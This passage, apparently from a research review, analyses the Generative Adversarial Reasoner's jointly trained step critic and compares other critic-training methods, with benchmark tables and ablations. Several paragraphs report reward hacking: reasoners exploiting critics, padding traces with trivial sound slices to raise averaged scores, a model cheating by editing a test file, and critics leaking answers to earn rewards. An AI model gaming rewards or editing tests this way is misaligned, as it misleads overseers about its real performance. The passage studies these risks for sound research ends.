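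In the second row both rewards favour the wrong verdict, so adding them cannot help a critic that always recognizes both errors and authorship. A less capable critic is better protected because it may be unable to tell a sound slice in a failed trace from a reference slice. The discriminator reward favours YES for reference slices, so it also pulls the critic's score for the sound slice back up. In the third row, the discriminator reward may expose an unsound slice that led to a right answer by luck, if the reference rarely contains similar slices. This is probably the best case for calling the rewards complementary, but it requires a critic that can detect errors without being able to tell who wrote the slice.

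The weights matter as well. Suppose that the reasoner has come to match the reference exactly, that M is the probability of a YES, and that the alignment reward covers only the reasoner's slices. For a slice that is certain to lead to a right answer, the best M then satisfies

1/M − 1/(1 − M) + 0.5 = 0

The solution is a score of 0.56 for a slice that is certain to lead to a right answer and 0.44 for one that is certain to lead to a wrong answer. The discriminator reward keeps both scores close to one half, even though the critic can predict the result perfectly. If the software draws each verdict at random with these probabilities, the expected slice reward of a 20-slice trace is 0.12 higher when its answer is right than when it is wrong, and chance alone gives each trace's slice reward a standard deviation of 0.11.

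Real training need not get near this state. The joint stage lasts only 400 steps, and the reasoner also has to produce right answers. The critic learned to judge soundness from o4-mini in the first stage, and it may keep much of that ability.

### Noise, inconsistency and weak discrimination

Liu and colleagues do not say which parts of their method address which of the three faults they find in prompted critics, but most parts address one of them. They address weak discrimination by giving the critic short slices and balanced examples, and by continuing to train it so that it learns to detect subtler errors as the reasoner improves. A drawback of short slices is that a step that relies on a condition proved several slices earlier may look sound by itself even when it is wrong. Mistakes of this kind were among those that critics missed in olympiad proofs.

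Averaging many slice verdicts reduces noise, as does GRPO's use of many traces. Liu and colleagues describe no repeated verdicts on the same slice, so each verdict comes from a single run of the critic. Averaging over slices does not remove any bias the verdicts share.

Inconsistency across prompts and formats matters less here because the critic is trained and used with one prompt and one format. Joint training is meant to keep the critic's standard suited to the reasoner's current output. However, the alignment reward introduces another inconsistency, because it can reward opposite verdicts on identical text. If eight attempts share an opening slice and five succeed, the critic earns a reward for answering YES on that slice in five cases and NO in the other three.

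### Details the paper leaves open

The discriminator reward is calculated from a probability, M, but the critic writes YES or NO. If M were 1 for YES and 0 for NO, a single mistake would put log 0 in the reward and make it minus infinity. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used the model's internal probability of the word YES, the share of YES verdicts over repeated runs, or a value kept slightly away from 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their critic a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one.

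The prompt concerns the quality of the reasoning and doesn't mention a reference. A single YES therefore apparently has to mean both "sound" and "from the reference", although the formulas use separate symbols for the slice verdict and the probability that a slice is real. It is also unclear whether the reference slices count towards the alignment reward.

GRPO compares a group of outputs, each with its own reward. The reasoner's group consists of several answers to one question. The critic's could be several critiques of one slice or of one trace, and the choice changes how credit is assigned. Liu and colleagues define the critic's rewards as averages over slices, but they don't explain how they assign a reward to each critique or what happens if the critic reaches 128 tokens before giving a verdict.

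It is also unclear how much the critic sees besides the slice. In one printed example, the slice gives the minimum of an expression as 15 but doesn't include the expression. The critic answers YES, and its rationale gives the expression as √(x² + 144) + √((15 − x)² + 81). The critic may have been shown the problem or earlier slices, or it may have made the formula up. Either the slice or the rationale is wrong, because the roots are at least 12 and 9, so their sum is at least 21.

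## What the Generative Adversarial Reasoner's experiments show

Both reasoners got better at mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested them without their critics on seven sets of problems and counted how often a single attempt reached the right answer. They trained each reasoner three times and tested each copy ten times, so every score after training is an average over 30 runs:

| Problem set | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
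|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.0 → 61.3 | 43.7 → 53.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.0 → 44.3 | 30.3 → 36.2 |
| MATH500 | 94.3 → 94.8 | 88.1 → 91.3 |
| GSM8K | 90.6 → 92.2 | 82.9 → 85.2 |
| AMC23 | 90.3 → 92.5 | 84.5 → 90.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.5 → 54.8 | 48.2 → 50.9 |
| LiveMathBench-Hard | 18.4 → 24.9 | 18.5 → 22.4 |

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, the Qwen model's gain of 7.3 points means about two more right answers, and the Llama model's gain of 10.0 points means three more. Liu and colleagues also report some gains as percentages of the starting score, which makes them look much larger. For example, the Qwen model's 35.3% gain on LiveMathBench-Hard is a rise from 18.4 to 24.9.

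For both models, training removed the largest share of earlier failures on AMC23, an easier contest, where failures fell by 23% for Qwen and 35% for Llama. On LiveMathBench-Hard, they fell by only 8% and 5%. The Generative Adversarial Reasoner paper stresses the gains on the hardest sets, but those sets also left the most room for improvement.

The improvement on AIME 2025 is evidence for the method. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other teams had made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Most were not significantly better than the original model, and two that improved on AIME 2024 did not improve much on AIME 2025.

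These scores compare each reasoner with its starting model, but ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers would also have improved it. Liu and colleagues report a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning only for the Qwen model on the two AIME sets, so we don't know how much of the Llama model's 10-point gain came from the critic.

### How much the critic contributes

The ablation tests add one part of the method at a time to the Qwen model. In this table, "change" is the difference from the row above:

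| Setup | AIME 2024 | Change | AIME 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | | 38.0 | |
| Ordinary training on final answers | 56.3 | +2.3 | 40.7 | +2.7 |
| With a fixed, untuned critic | 56.7 | +0.4 | 40.4 | −0.3 |
| With a fixed, tuned critic that reads slices | 58.6 | +1.9 | 42.0 | +1.6 |
| With a jointly trained critic | 61.3 | +2.7 | 44.3 | +2.3 |

Ordinary training accounts for about a third of the 7.3-point total gain on AIME 2024 and over two fifths of the 6.3-point total gain on AIME 2025. The whole method adds 5.0 and 3.6 points to ordinary training, and these figures are a fairer measure of its value than the total gains.

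Even the fairer figures come from only 30 problems, and scores on so few can vary widely between runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), 25 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model from the same family, scored between 60.0 and 80.0 on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the Qwen-7B model varies as much, the standard error is about 1.1 points (6/√30) for an average of 30 runs and about 1.6 points for the difference between two such averages.

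By that calculation, the 5.0 points that the whole method adds are very unlikely to be luck. The 2.7 points that joint training adds over a fixed critic could more easily be luck, although a similar gain on AIME 2025 makes that less likely. The untuned critic's effect is indistinguishable from zero. The calculation accounts only for randomness in answering. Results also vary between training runs, and three runs are too few to estimate that variation well. Liu and colleagues report averages without any measure of spread.

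The outcome-only control also scored well below what other teams have reached with that kind of reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of models trained with automatically checked rewards, lists Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which started from the same Qwen-7B model, at 69.8 on AIME 2024 and 52.3 on AIME 2025. The training data and amount of training differ, so this comparison doesn't test the critic, but it leaves open whether a critic would improve a stronger outcome-only run.

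### What the ablation cannot separate

The comparison between the untuned and tuned critics is the most relevant to prompted critics. Both are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but the untuned one graded whole solutions. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the other on o4-mini's labels, gave it short slices, and had it write a brief analysis before its verdict and a rationale after it. The extra 1.9 points could come from any of these changes. The paper doesn't test the untuned critic on slices, which would have shown how much prompting alone can do.

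The Generative Adversarial Reasoner paper also did not test a strong prompted critic, not even o4-mini, which it had already used to label the training slices. The ablation shows that one very small model, prompted to grade long traces, was of no measurable use as a source of rewards. This is little evidence about prompted critics in general, and the ablation did not test whether voting or better instructions would have helped.

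The comparison between a fixed and a jointly trained critic is ambiguous in a similar way. Joint training keeps the critic up to date with the reasoner, as intended, but it also gives the critic more training and shows it many more reference slices. A critic given the same extra training beforehand and then kept fixed would have separated these effects. Wu et al. (2026) provide some indirect support for updating the critic in *RLAC*, where critics updated during training also worked better than fixed ones in free-form writing and code.

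Two further runs each updated the critic with only one of its two rewards. The alignment reward, which favours verdicts that match the final result, gave 59.4 on AIME 2024 and 42.8 on AIME 2025. The discriminator reward, which favours telling the reasoner's slices from reference slices, gave 60.2 and 43.3. Using both rewards gave the best results, but only by 1.1 and 1.0 points over the discriminator reward alone. The two single-reward runs also differ by less than a point on each test, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

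The slightly better result for the discriminator reward, if it is real, may come from imitation. That reward can make the reasoner write more like the model that produced the reference slices, whether or not the critic gets better at finding errors. The paper does not include a control that fine-tunes the reasoner directly on the same reference material, which would have shown how much imitation alone improves results.

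### Slice length

Accuracy depended heavily on how much text the critic judged at once. The last column of this table is an illustration, not a measurement. It shows how often a slice would contain a flaw if every 160 tokens had an independent 25% chance of containing one:

| Slice length in tokens | AIME 2024 | Slices with a flaw (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 57.4 | 25% |
| 320 | 61.3 | 44% |
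| 480 | 61.5 | 58% |
| 560 | 61.4 | 63% |
| 800 | 61.0 | 76% |
| 960 | 59.3 | 82% |
| 1,120 | 56.5 | 87% |
| 1,440 | 56.8 | 92% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how varied the labels are. In the illustration, yes and no are about equally common between 320 and 480 tokens. At 1,440 tokens, even a perfect critic would reject 92% of slices, so most answers would get similar scores, leaving little difference between them for GRPO to use. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many yes and no verdicts the critic gave at each length. Long slices may also be harder to judge. A 6,400-token trace also yields about 40 verdicts at 160 tokens per slice but only four or five at 1,440, so chance affects the average more when slices are long.

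With slices of 1,120 tokens or more, the full method scores about the same as ordinary training (56.3) and the untuned critic (56.7). Tuning and joint training together seem to add almost nothing when the critic reads too much text at once. This makes it more likely that the untuned critic failed at least partly because it had to grade whole solutions, and would have done better on slices.

Where the traces are cut also matters. Cutting every trace into pieces of a fixed number of tokens, regardless of line breaks and words such as "Therefore", lowered the score from 61.3 to 58.7, a loss of 2.6 points that is about as large as the gain from joint training.

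### Training time and the run without answers

The paper gives training times for several versions, all with the Qwen model:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on final answers | 56.3 | 16 |
| Full method | 61.3 | 19 |
| Full method, no limit on the critic's output | 60.8 | 43 |
| Full method, slices cut by a language model | 61.6 | 35 |
| Critic's score only, first three slices | 57.7 | 6 |

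The full method takes 19 hours, three hours (19%) longer than ordinary training. Without the limit of 128 tokens on each critique, it would take more than twice as long with no gain in accuracy. Using a language model to find the best places to cut the reasoning also brings no clear benefit. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the 19 hours include the critic's first training stage, and the cost of o4-mini's labels is extra.

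In the fastest version, the reasoner stops after three slices, at most about 960 tokens, and never reaches an answer. Its only reward is the critic's score. Liu and colleagues conclude that this version is both faster and more accurate than ordinary training. It is clearly faster, by ten hours, but the 1.4-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy was about the same.

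That would still be a useful result, because it suggests a way to train on problems that have no checkable answer. Liu and colleagues name mathematical proofs as an application but did not test any. The alignment reward depends on a final answer, which these short traces lack, so the critic presumably learned from the discriminator reward alone, though the paper does not explain this.

Other teams have had mixed results with rewards that come only from a discriminator. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for fixes that a discriminator classified as human-written. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were not correct any more often. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, matched the results of exact answer-checking on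 multiplication and two other tasks. Their method needed a sufficiently capable judge and, on one task, 4,000 training steps, ten times as many as Liu and colleagues used in their main experiment. The tasks had short, exact answers, which gave the judge few differences in style to use.

### Code and the imitation test

After training on competition problems, the Qwen model improved on all three programming benchmarks, rising from 37.4 to 43.6 on LiveCodeBench, from 40.4 to 42.7 on HumanEval and from 37.8 to 39.3 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The reward gave equal weight to the program's results on public tests, the critic's score, and a point for putting the code in a properly marked block. The results show that the method can run on code, but Liu and colleagues report no version without the critic, so the gains may come from the tests or the formatting rather than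 the critic.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether the method can teach a reasoner another model's style. They used a dataset with two reasoning traces for each question, one by Google's Gemini and one by DeepSeek-R1. They trained a critic for 1,000 steps to tell the two apart, then trained it jointly with the reasoner for 3,000 steps, using only the first three slices of each trace. The reasoner never saw Gemini's traces, so it had to learn their style from the critic's scores.

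Ten students, seven of them doctoral, then studied the two styles and looked at 200 pairs of slices, one by the reasoner and one by Gemini, in random order. They identified the Gemini slice 82.3% of the time before the reasoner's training and 55.9% of the time afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that a critic's score can pass on a style, and it strengthens the suspicion that some of the gain in the main experiment came from imitating R1. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the imitating reasoner solved more problems or made fewer errors. *TraceForge* is explicit that its ratings measure how authentic a trace looks, not whether the reasoning is correct.

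### Checking the printed judgments

Liu and colleagues print eight of the critic's judgments from training. Checking the mathematics shows that most of the verdicts are correct, but some of the accompanying reasoning is not.

In one example, the critic answered YES to a minimum of 15, but its rationale gives the expression as √(x² + 144) + √((15 − x)² + 81). This is the distance from (x, 0) to (0, 12) plus the distance from (x, 0) to (15, −9). The sum is smallest when the three points lie on a straight line, so the minimum is √(15² + 21²) = √666, or about 25.8. If the critic's formula is the one in the original problem, the critic accepted a wrong answer. The paper does not include the problem, though, so the reasoner may have been right about a different expression, in which case the critic reached the right verdict but justified it with a formula that contradicts it.

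In the "wise" numbers example, the critic objected to the missing count, but its mistake about 1 is part of the same mistake that leads to the wrong answer. The wise numbers are the odd numbers from 3 upwards and the multiples of 4 from 8 upwards, so 2687 is the 2013th. It would be the 2015th, as the reasoner claimed, only if 1 and 4 were wrongly included.

In a third judgment, apparently on the same problem, the critic catches one error in a slice but misses a similar one. The slice contains the claim that every odd number and every positive multiple of 4 is wise. The critic correctly identifies 4 as an exception, because the only way to write it as a difference of squares is 2² − 0². But it accepts the claim about odd numbers, although 1 can only be written as 1² − 0² and so fails for the same reason.

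The reasoner's reward uses only the critic's yes-or-no judgment, so errors in a rationale don't affect it directly. But readers can't rely on a flawed rationale to explain what went wrong, and Liu and colleagues present such explanations as one of the method's benefits. Nobody can estimate the critic's accuracy from the eight examples, because Liu and colleagues selected them.

### The critic's accuracy

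Liu and colleagues state that joint training improves the critic's "evaluation accuracy", but they report no detection rate, acceptance rate or self-consistency for the critic at any stage. They motivate the method by describing prompted critics as noisy, inconsistent and less discriminative, yet they did not measure any of these faults in either the prompted or the trained critic.

It would have been fairly easy to test the critic directly by running it on *ProcessBench* before any training, after the first stage and after joint training, and repeating each verdict a few times. Bou and colleagues did something comparable when they measured their judge's accuracy throughout training, along with how closely its scores tracked the size of the generator's errors. Without such figures, the reasoner's better answers are the only evidence that the critic improved, and a critic that merely rewarded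 an R1-like style could also have produced some of the improvement in those answers.

The claim that the reasoning itself improved has the same gap. Nobody counted the wrong steps in the reasoner's traces before and after training. Models often reach right answers through faulty steps, so more right answers are not enough to show that the reasoning improved.

Liu and colleagues also claim better calibration, but their evidence is about the reasoner's entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy and makes a model's answers less varied. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model's average entropy barely changed, from 5.27% to 5.20%, and its wrong answers included fewer cases of extreme uncertainty. That is welcome, but calibration normally means that a model's confidence matches its success rate, and they did not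 test this. They also compared the reasoner only with its starting model, so ordinary training might have preserved entropy just as well.

It is also unclear whether the reasoner learned to exploit the critic. Liu and colleagues warn that a critic in joint training may drift towards approving everything, but they don't report acceptance rates over time. Trace lengths would help too, because the slice reward is an average that padding can raise. A trace with 2 bad slices out of 20 scores 90%, and adding 20 trivial but sound slices raises the score to 95% without fixing the bad ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiments with stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the model's stories varied widely in length during training.

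The way the rewards are combined may matter. Liu and colleagues add the critic's score to the outcome reward, so a wrong answer can still earn up to 1 for its reasoning. Damani and colleagues multiply the two instead, so a wrong answer earns nothing. They describe a method matching Liu and colleagues' as the closest to their own. In their comparison, the choice made little difference to bug fixing, but multiplying discouraged cheating much better in an arithmetic task where the model could cheat by editing the test file. The danger is smaller in mathematics with a fixed answer key, because the reasoner has no test file to edit. Multiplying would also remove any reward for good reasoning in a failed attempt.

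Liu and colleagues promised to release their code and trained models, but no independent team appears to have published a replication. Their two starting models date from early 2025 and are weak by the standards of late 2026. It is an open question whether a small critic can still improve a much stronger reasoner.

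## Other ways to train a step critic

Liu and colleagues did not measure whether their critic became better at judging steps. Most teams that train critics in other ways did measure this, so their results show more directly which rewards improve a critic's verdicts. Some of these rewards depend on whether the verdict is correct, and others on whether the critique helps the reasoner do better on a second attempt.

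### Right verdicts and useful critiques

A critic can give the right verdict and still be of little help to the model that has to fix the solution. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, all with correct verdicts. On solutions to AIME 2025 problems, the accuracy of the model's verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the reasoner revised its solutions using the fine-tuned model's critiques, it solved only 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% using critiques from the model before fine-tuning.

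Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that correct verdicts often followed from flawed or superficial reasoning, and that the advice was vague. The accuracy figure may also overstate the critic's ability. The reasoner's first attempts were right only 14.4% of the time, so if the figure is plain accuracy, a critic that rejected everything would have scored 85.6%.

They therefore added reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic reads a problem and a complete solution, reasons at length, gives one verdict on the solution and suggests improvements. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a wrong solution, the reasoner uses the critique to write eight revisions, and the critic also receives a reward equal to the fraction of them that reach the right answer. Three correct revisions would bring its total reward to 1.375. Training updates only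 the critic.

Training used the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, then added the revision reward for another 300. After one round of revision, the reasoner solved 21.2% of the AIME 2025 problems. It solved 19.6% with a critic trained on the verdict reward alone for all 900 steps, so most of the improvement came from that reward. With a stronger pair of models from DeepSeek's R1 family, adding the revision reward raised the score on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3%, but scores on AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems fell slightly.

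Neither reward uses step labels, yet the critics also got better at locating errors. On *ProcessBench*, training raised average balanced F1 from 49.7 to 68.0 for the prompted Qwen model and from 68.8 to 77.1 for the R1 model. The critics write prose, so another model extracted the number of the first wrong step from each critique. Longer reasoning probably accounts for part of the gain. The average critique grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1 critic, so the trained critics take several times more compute to run.

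A critic can earn the full revision reward without explaining the error if it solves the problem and includes the answer in its advice. Tang and colleagues filtered the fine-tuning data to remove critiques that risked leaking solutions, but the reward doesn't penalise leaks.

GenPRM (2025), another trained critic, addresses superficial judgement by reasoning and running code before it judges a step. Running code can show whether a calculation is right, but it helps less with a proof that leaves out a case.

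### Imperfect labels, and no labels at all

Automatic step labels are easy to produce but often wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct them in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They collected about a million steps from 128,000 solutions and had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight continuations from each step. They labeled a step as right if at least one continuation reached the correct answer.

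This rule accepts wrong steps that the model later corrects. A second model therefore checked the successful continuations, and those that explicitly corrected the step no longer counted as evidence for the step. On a set of human-labelled steps, this raised the accuracy of the automatic labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%.

The critic, a process reward model, then revised its own training data. After each round of training, it scored all the steps again, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Where a score differed from the existing label by more than a set threshold, the score replaced the label for the next round. The critic's results on *ProcessBench* improved at both stages:

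| Training labels | Detection, MATH | Acceptance, MATH | Balanced F1, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original automatic labels | 21.5% | 77.8% | 30.4 |
| After discounting self-corrections | 41.9% | 78.5% | 44.3 |
| After the critic's own revisions | 55.2% | 79.8% | 57.4 |

The published detection and acceptance rates imply an average of about 47 for the middle row. Measured against human labels, detection more than doubled without a fall in acceptance, even though a critic that rewrites its own labels could easily reinforce its mistakes. The critic remained weak on olympiad problems, where it detected about a third of the errors and accepted about 60% of the sound solutions. When it chose among eight solutions to each problem, it was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a simple majority vote.

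Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a critic with no step labels and no answer key. They insert a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step, then record the probability that a language model gives to each sign. Suppose that the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step of a three-step solution, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third. Each possible location of the first error then gets a score:

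| First wrong step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

The actual method adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking. It also scores several solutions in one long text, so the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a critic built on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to pick error locations that score highly. The trained critic reads one solution at a time.

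On *ProcessBench*, the critic was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the original model was when it picked the highest-scoring location for each solution separately. The original model was evidently better able to find errors than its separate judgements showed, much as Naik and colleagues found with their prompts. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a critic trained on human labels for the same solutions.

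The joint score could become very high when every solution in a batch had the same label, wherever the errors were. Gadetsky and colleagues corrected the score for this and added a bonus for spreading probability over several locations, adjusting the bonus until the critic no longer gave the same answer every time. These measures can't correct errors that the original model makes consistently. When the critic served as a reward, reasoners still exploited it, but less often and less severely than they exploited the critic trained on human labels.

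### Planted errors

In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a "sneaky generator" inserts errors into correct steps and a critic tries to find them. Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator receives a problem, the solution so far and a correct step, chooses one of five types of error, and rewrites the step to include it. The critic sees the solution only up to and including that step, writes a short analysis and judges the step.

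A rewritten step may still be correct, so a third model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step is used in the game only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step succeed and all of those from the rewritten step fail. This strict test gives cleaner labels, but it means the critic trains mostly on errors from which the solver can't recover.

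In each contest, the winner earns 1 and the loser earns −1. The generator also loses if its change does not make the solver fail. This condition was necessary. When Chen and colleagues left such failures out of the generator's training, only 12.1% of its changes made the solver fail, down from 21.5% before the game began.

The critic's accuracy on steps from *ProcessBench* rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. A prompted reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 75.2%. These figures are for equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so they aren't comparable with ordinary *ProcessBench* scores. Results on two other collections separate detecting wrong steps from accepting right ones. These are PRM800K, the human labels that Lightman and colleagues released, and DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning traces.

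| Critic | Detection, PRM800K | Acceptance, PRM800K | Detection, DeltaBench | Acceptance, DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| After one round | 86.1% | 59.4% | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% |

On PRM800K, the critic first became stricter and then became more balanced again. On DeltaBench, its error detection fell by 11 points over the two rounds, and its balanced accuracy improved only because it accepted far more correct steps. Training on planted errors therefore did not always make the critic better at finding natural ones.

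The second round improved the critic only when the generator played against the original critic. The newest generator fooled the newest critic in 13.2% of games, and training on those games lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator fooled the original critic in 32.5% of games, and training on those produced the 77.7% result. Chen and colleagues think that the critic learned little from an opponent it nearly always beat and may have overfitted. Joint training could have the same problem if either model becomes much stronger than the other.

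*SPC* reduces the need for human labels but doesn't remove it, because both models learned their roles from PRM800K, with help from GPT-4, before the game began.

### One final verdict as the reward

*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training the reasoner and the critic, updating the reasoner three times for each update to the critic. The reasoner starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the critic from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics. The critic writes a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the whole solution matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format.

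The Generative Adversarial Reasoner rewards the critic for every slice verdict that matches the final result. In *RL Tango*, by contrast, a critic can flag one step of a wrong 20-step solution, accept the other 19 and still earn the full reward for rejecting the solution. It therefore has no incentive to reject sound steps just because the answer is wrong, but it also has no direct incentive to flag the right step. A critic that worked out the answer itself and chose its step verdicts at random would earn just as much.

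The reasoner's reward is also more specific. In a solution of K steps, each accepted step earns 1/K and each rejected step earns −1/K. Each token's advantage includes the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so rejecting the seventh step lowers the advantage of steps 1 to 7 but not of later steps. The weight on these step rewards falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so that the reward from the answer key dominates by the time the reasoner has had a chance to learn the critic's weaknesses.

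On *ProcessBench*, the finished critic had a balanced F1 of 53.1 on grade-school problems, 48.2 on MATH, 37.8 on OlympiadBench and 36.3 on Omni-MATH, averaging 43.9. Prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 32.6. Zha and colleagues call this the best result for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but their table omits the 7-billion-parameter model that the *ProcessBench* team had trained on human labels, which averaged 56.5.

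They also used an artificial task, joining the last letter of each word in a list, in which software can check every step. Joint training improved the critic's verdicts on steps as well as its final verdicts. This shows that rewarding final verdicts can train a critic to judge steps, but the task makes this unusually easy. One wrong letter makes the answer wrong, so a right answer almost guarantees right steps, which is not true of hard mathematics.

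After 200 updates, the reasoner solved 81.4% of a 500-problem test, compared with 74.6% for ordinary GRPO, and 43.9% of OlympiadBench, compared with 36.9%. On AIME 2025 its score rose from 10% to 20%, a difference of three problems. Each score comes from one greedy attempt per problem, so the larger test sets provide better evidence.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to both solve problems and critique its own reasoning. After each reasoning step, the model writes a short critique and a score of 1 or 0. It first learned this format from about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers and, separately, for correctly judging its final answer. The critique reward applied only to the tokens in the critiques, and training switched between the two goals every 40 training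 steps.

The results, averaged over five problem sets, show what the critique reward contributed. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels, and the answer labels came from the answer key.

| Training | Wrong steps detected | Right steps accepted | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 31.1% | 94.3% | 11.4% | 98.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 31.6% | 93.9% | 21.2% | 95.7% |
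| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 57.3% | 85.1% | 42.6% | 89.8% |

Better reasoning alone barely improved the step verdicts, while the critique reward nearly doubled detection. The critique reward also produced more false alarms, but how many is uncertain because the count depends on which model labeled the steps. On AIME 2024, GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of the steps wrong, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 labeled only 10.1% wrong. About 48% of the critic's flags on those problems were right by GPT-5-mini's labels, but only about 27% would be right by Claude's.

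Adding the better critic's step verdicts to the reasoner's reward did not clearly improve the reasoner. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They concluded that the gain was not robust. The verdicts included so many false alarms that they may have been too unreliable to help, or they may have given the model little new information. Each version had only one training run.

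Both methods need an answer key, which proofs lack. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a proof-writing system from DeepSeek, trains its proof checker on expert scores instead. A second checker judges whether the faults that the first one reports are real, and the first checker loses some of its reward if it gives a flawed proof the right low score but invents the fault.

### Advice for a changing reasoner

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, reward a critic only for the improvement that follows its advice. Their method, ECHO, trains agents, which are models that act over many turns, on simulated shopping, household tasks, science experiments and web-style search. The agent makes an attempt and receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight alternative critiques, and the agent tries again with each one. If s₀ is the first score and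 s₁ the second, the critic earns

ln [(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)]

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.105, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.405. The larger reward near the top encourages the critic to look for small remaining faults once the agent performs well.

This critic gives no verdicts of its own, so ECHO provides no detection or acceptance rates. Its relevance is to the question of whether a fixed critic goes out of date. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without a critic, with a frozen critic and with an updated one:

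| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On the shopping task, the frozen critic helped early in training but fell behind later, which is consistent with its advice losing value. The common causes of the agent's failures, as described by Gemini 2.5 Pro, also changed between early and late training. The updated critic adapted to this change. On the shopping task, the share of its critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified precise errors rose from 13% to 42%.

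The frozen critic, however, appears to be the starting model with no training as a critic, so the comparison combines the benefit of training a critic at all with the benefit of keeping it up to date. On the science task, the agent scored 10 points lower with the frozen critic than with no critic, probably as much because the advice was poor as because it was outdated.

Li and colleagues used the shopping task to test whether a second attempt would improve even without a critique. Trying again raised the score by less than 1 point without a critique and by 5 to 8 points with one. The whole method took 11% to 25% longer than ordinary GRPO.

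*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key or environment to supply a score. A writer produces a draft, a critic criticises it, and the writer revises it. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then reads the draft, critique and revision and scores the critique from 1 to 10, based on whether it found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

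The reason for this reward is that the same advice can help one writer but not another. Larger critics wrote critiques that looked better on their own, but the same writer gained little from them on average. A larger writer gained much more than a smaller one from identical critiques. After training, Qwen3-8B improved its drafts by 2.8 points on a writing benchmark when it revised them with a critique of the same draft, compared with 0.6 points with a critique of a different draft and 1.0 points with no critique, so the critic's advice was specific and useful. Nobody compared its criticisms with human labels, so how accurately it finds faults has not been measured.

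### Shared errors, drift and answer prediction

When a critic and a reasoner learn from each other, they can come to accept the same mistakes. An external check limits this, and some methods have a stronger check than others. *RL Tango* and *Stepwise Think-Critique* use an answer key, ECHO uses the environment's score, and *SPC* tests planted errors with a separate solver. An answer key exposes a shared error only if the error changes the final answer. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model wrote that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs, when they equal 3 million, and then marked the step as correct.

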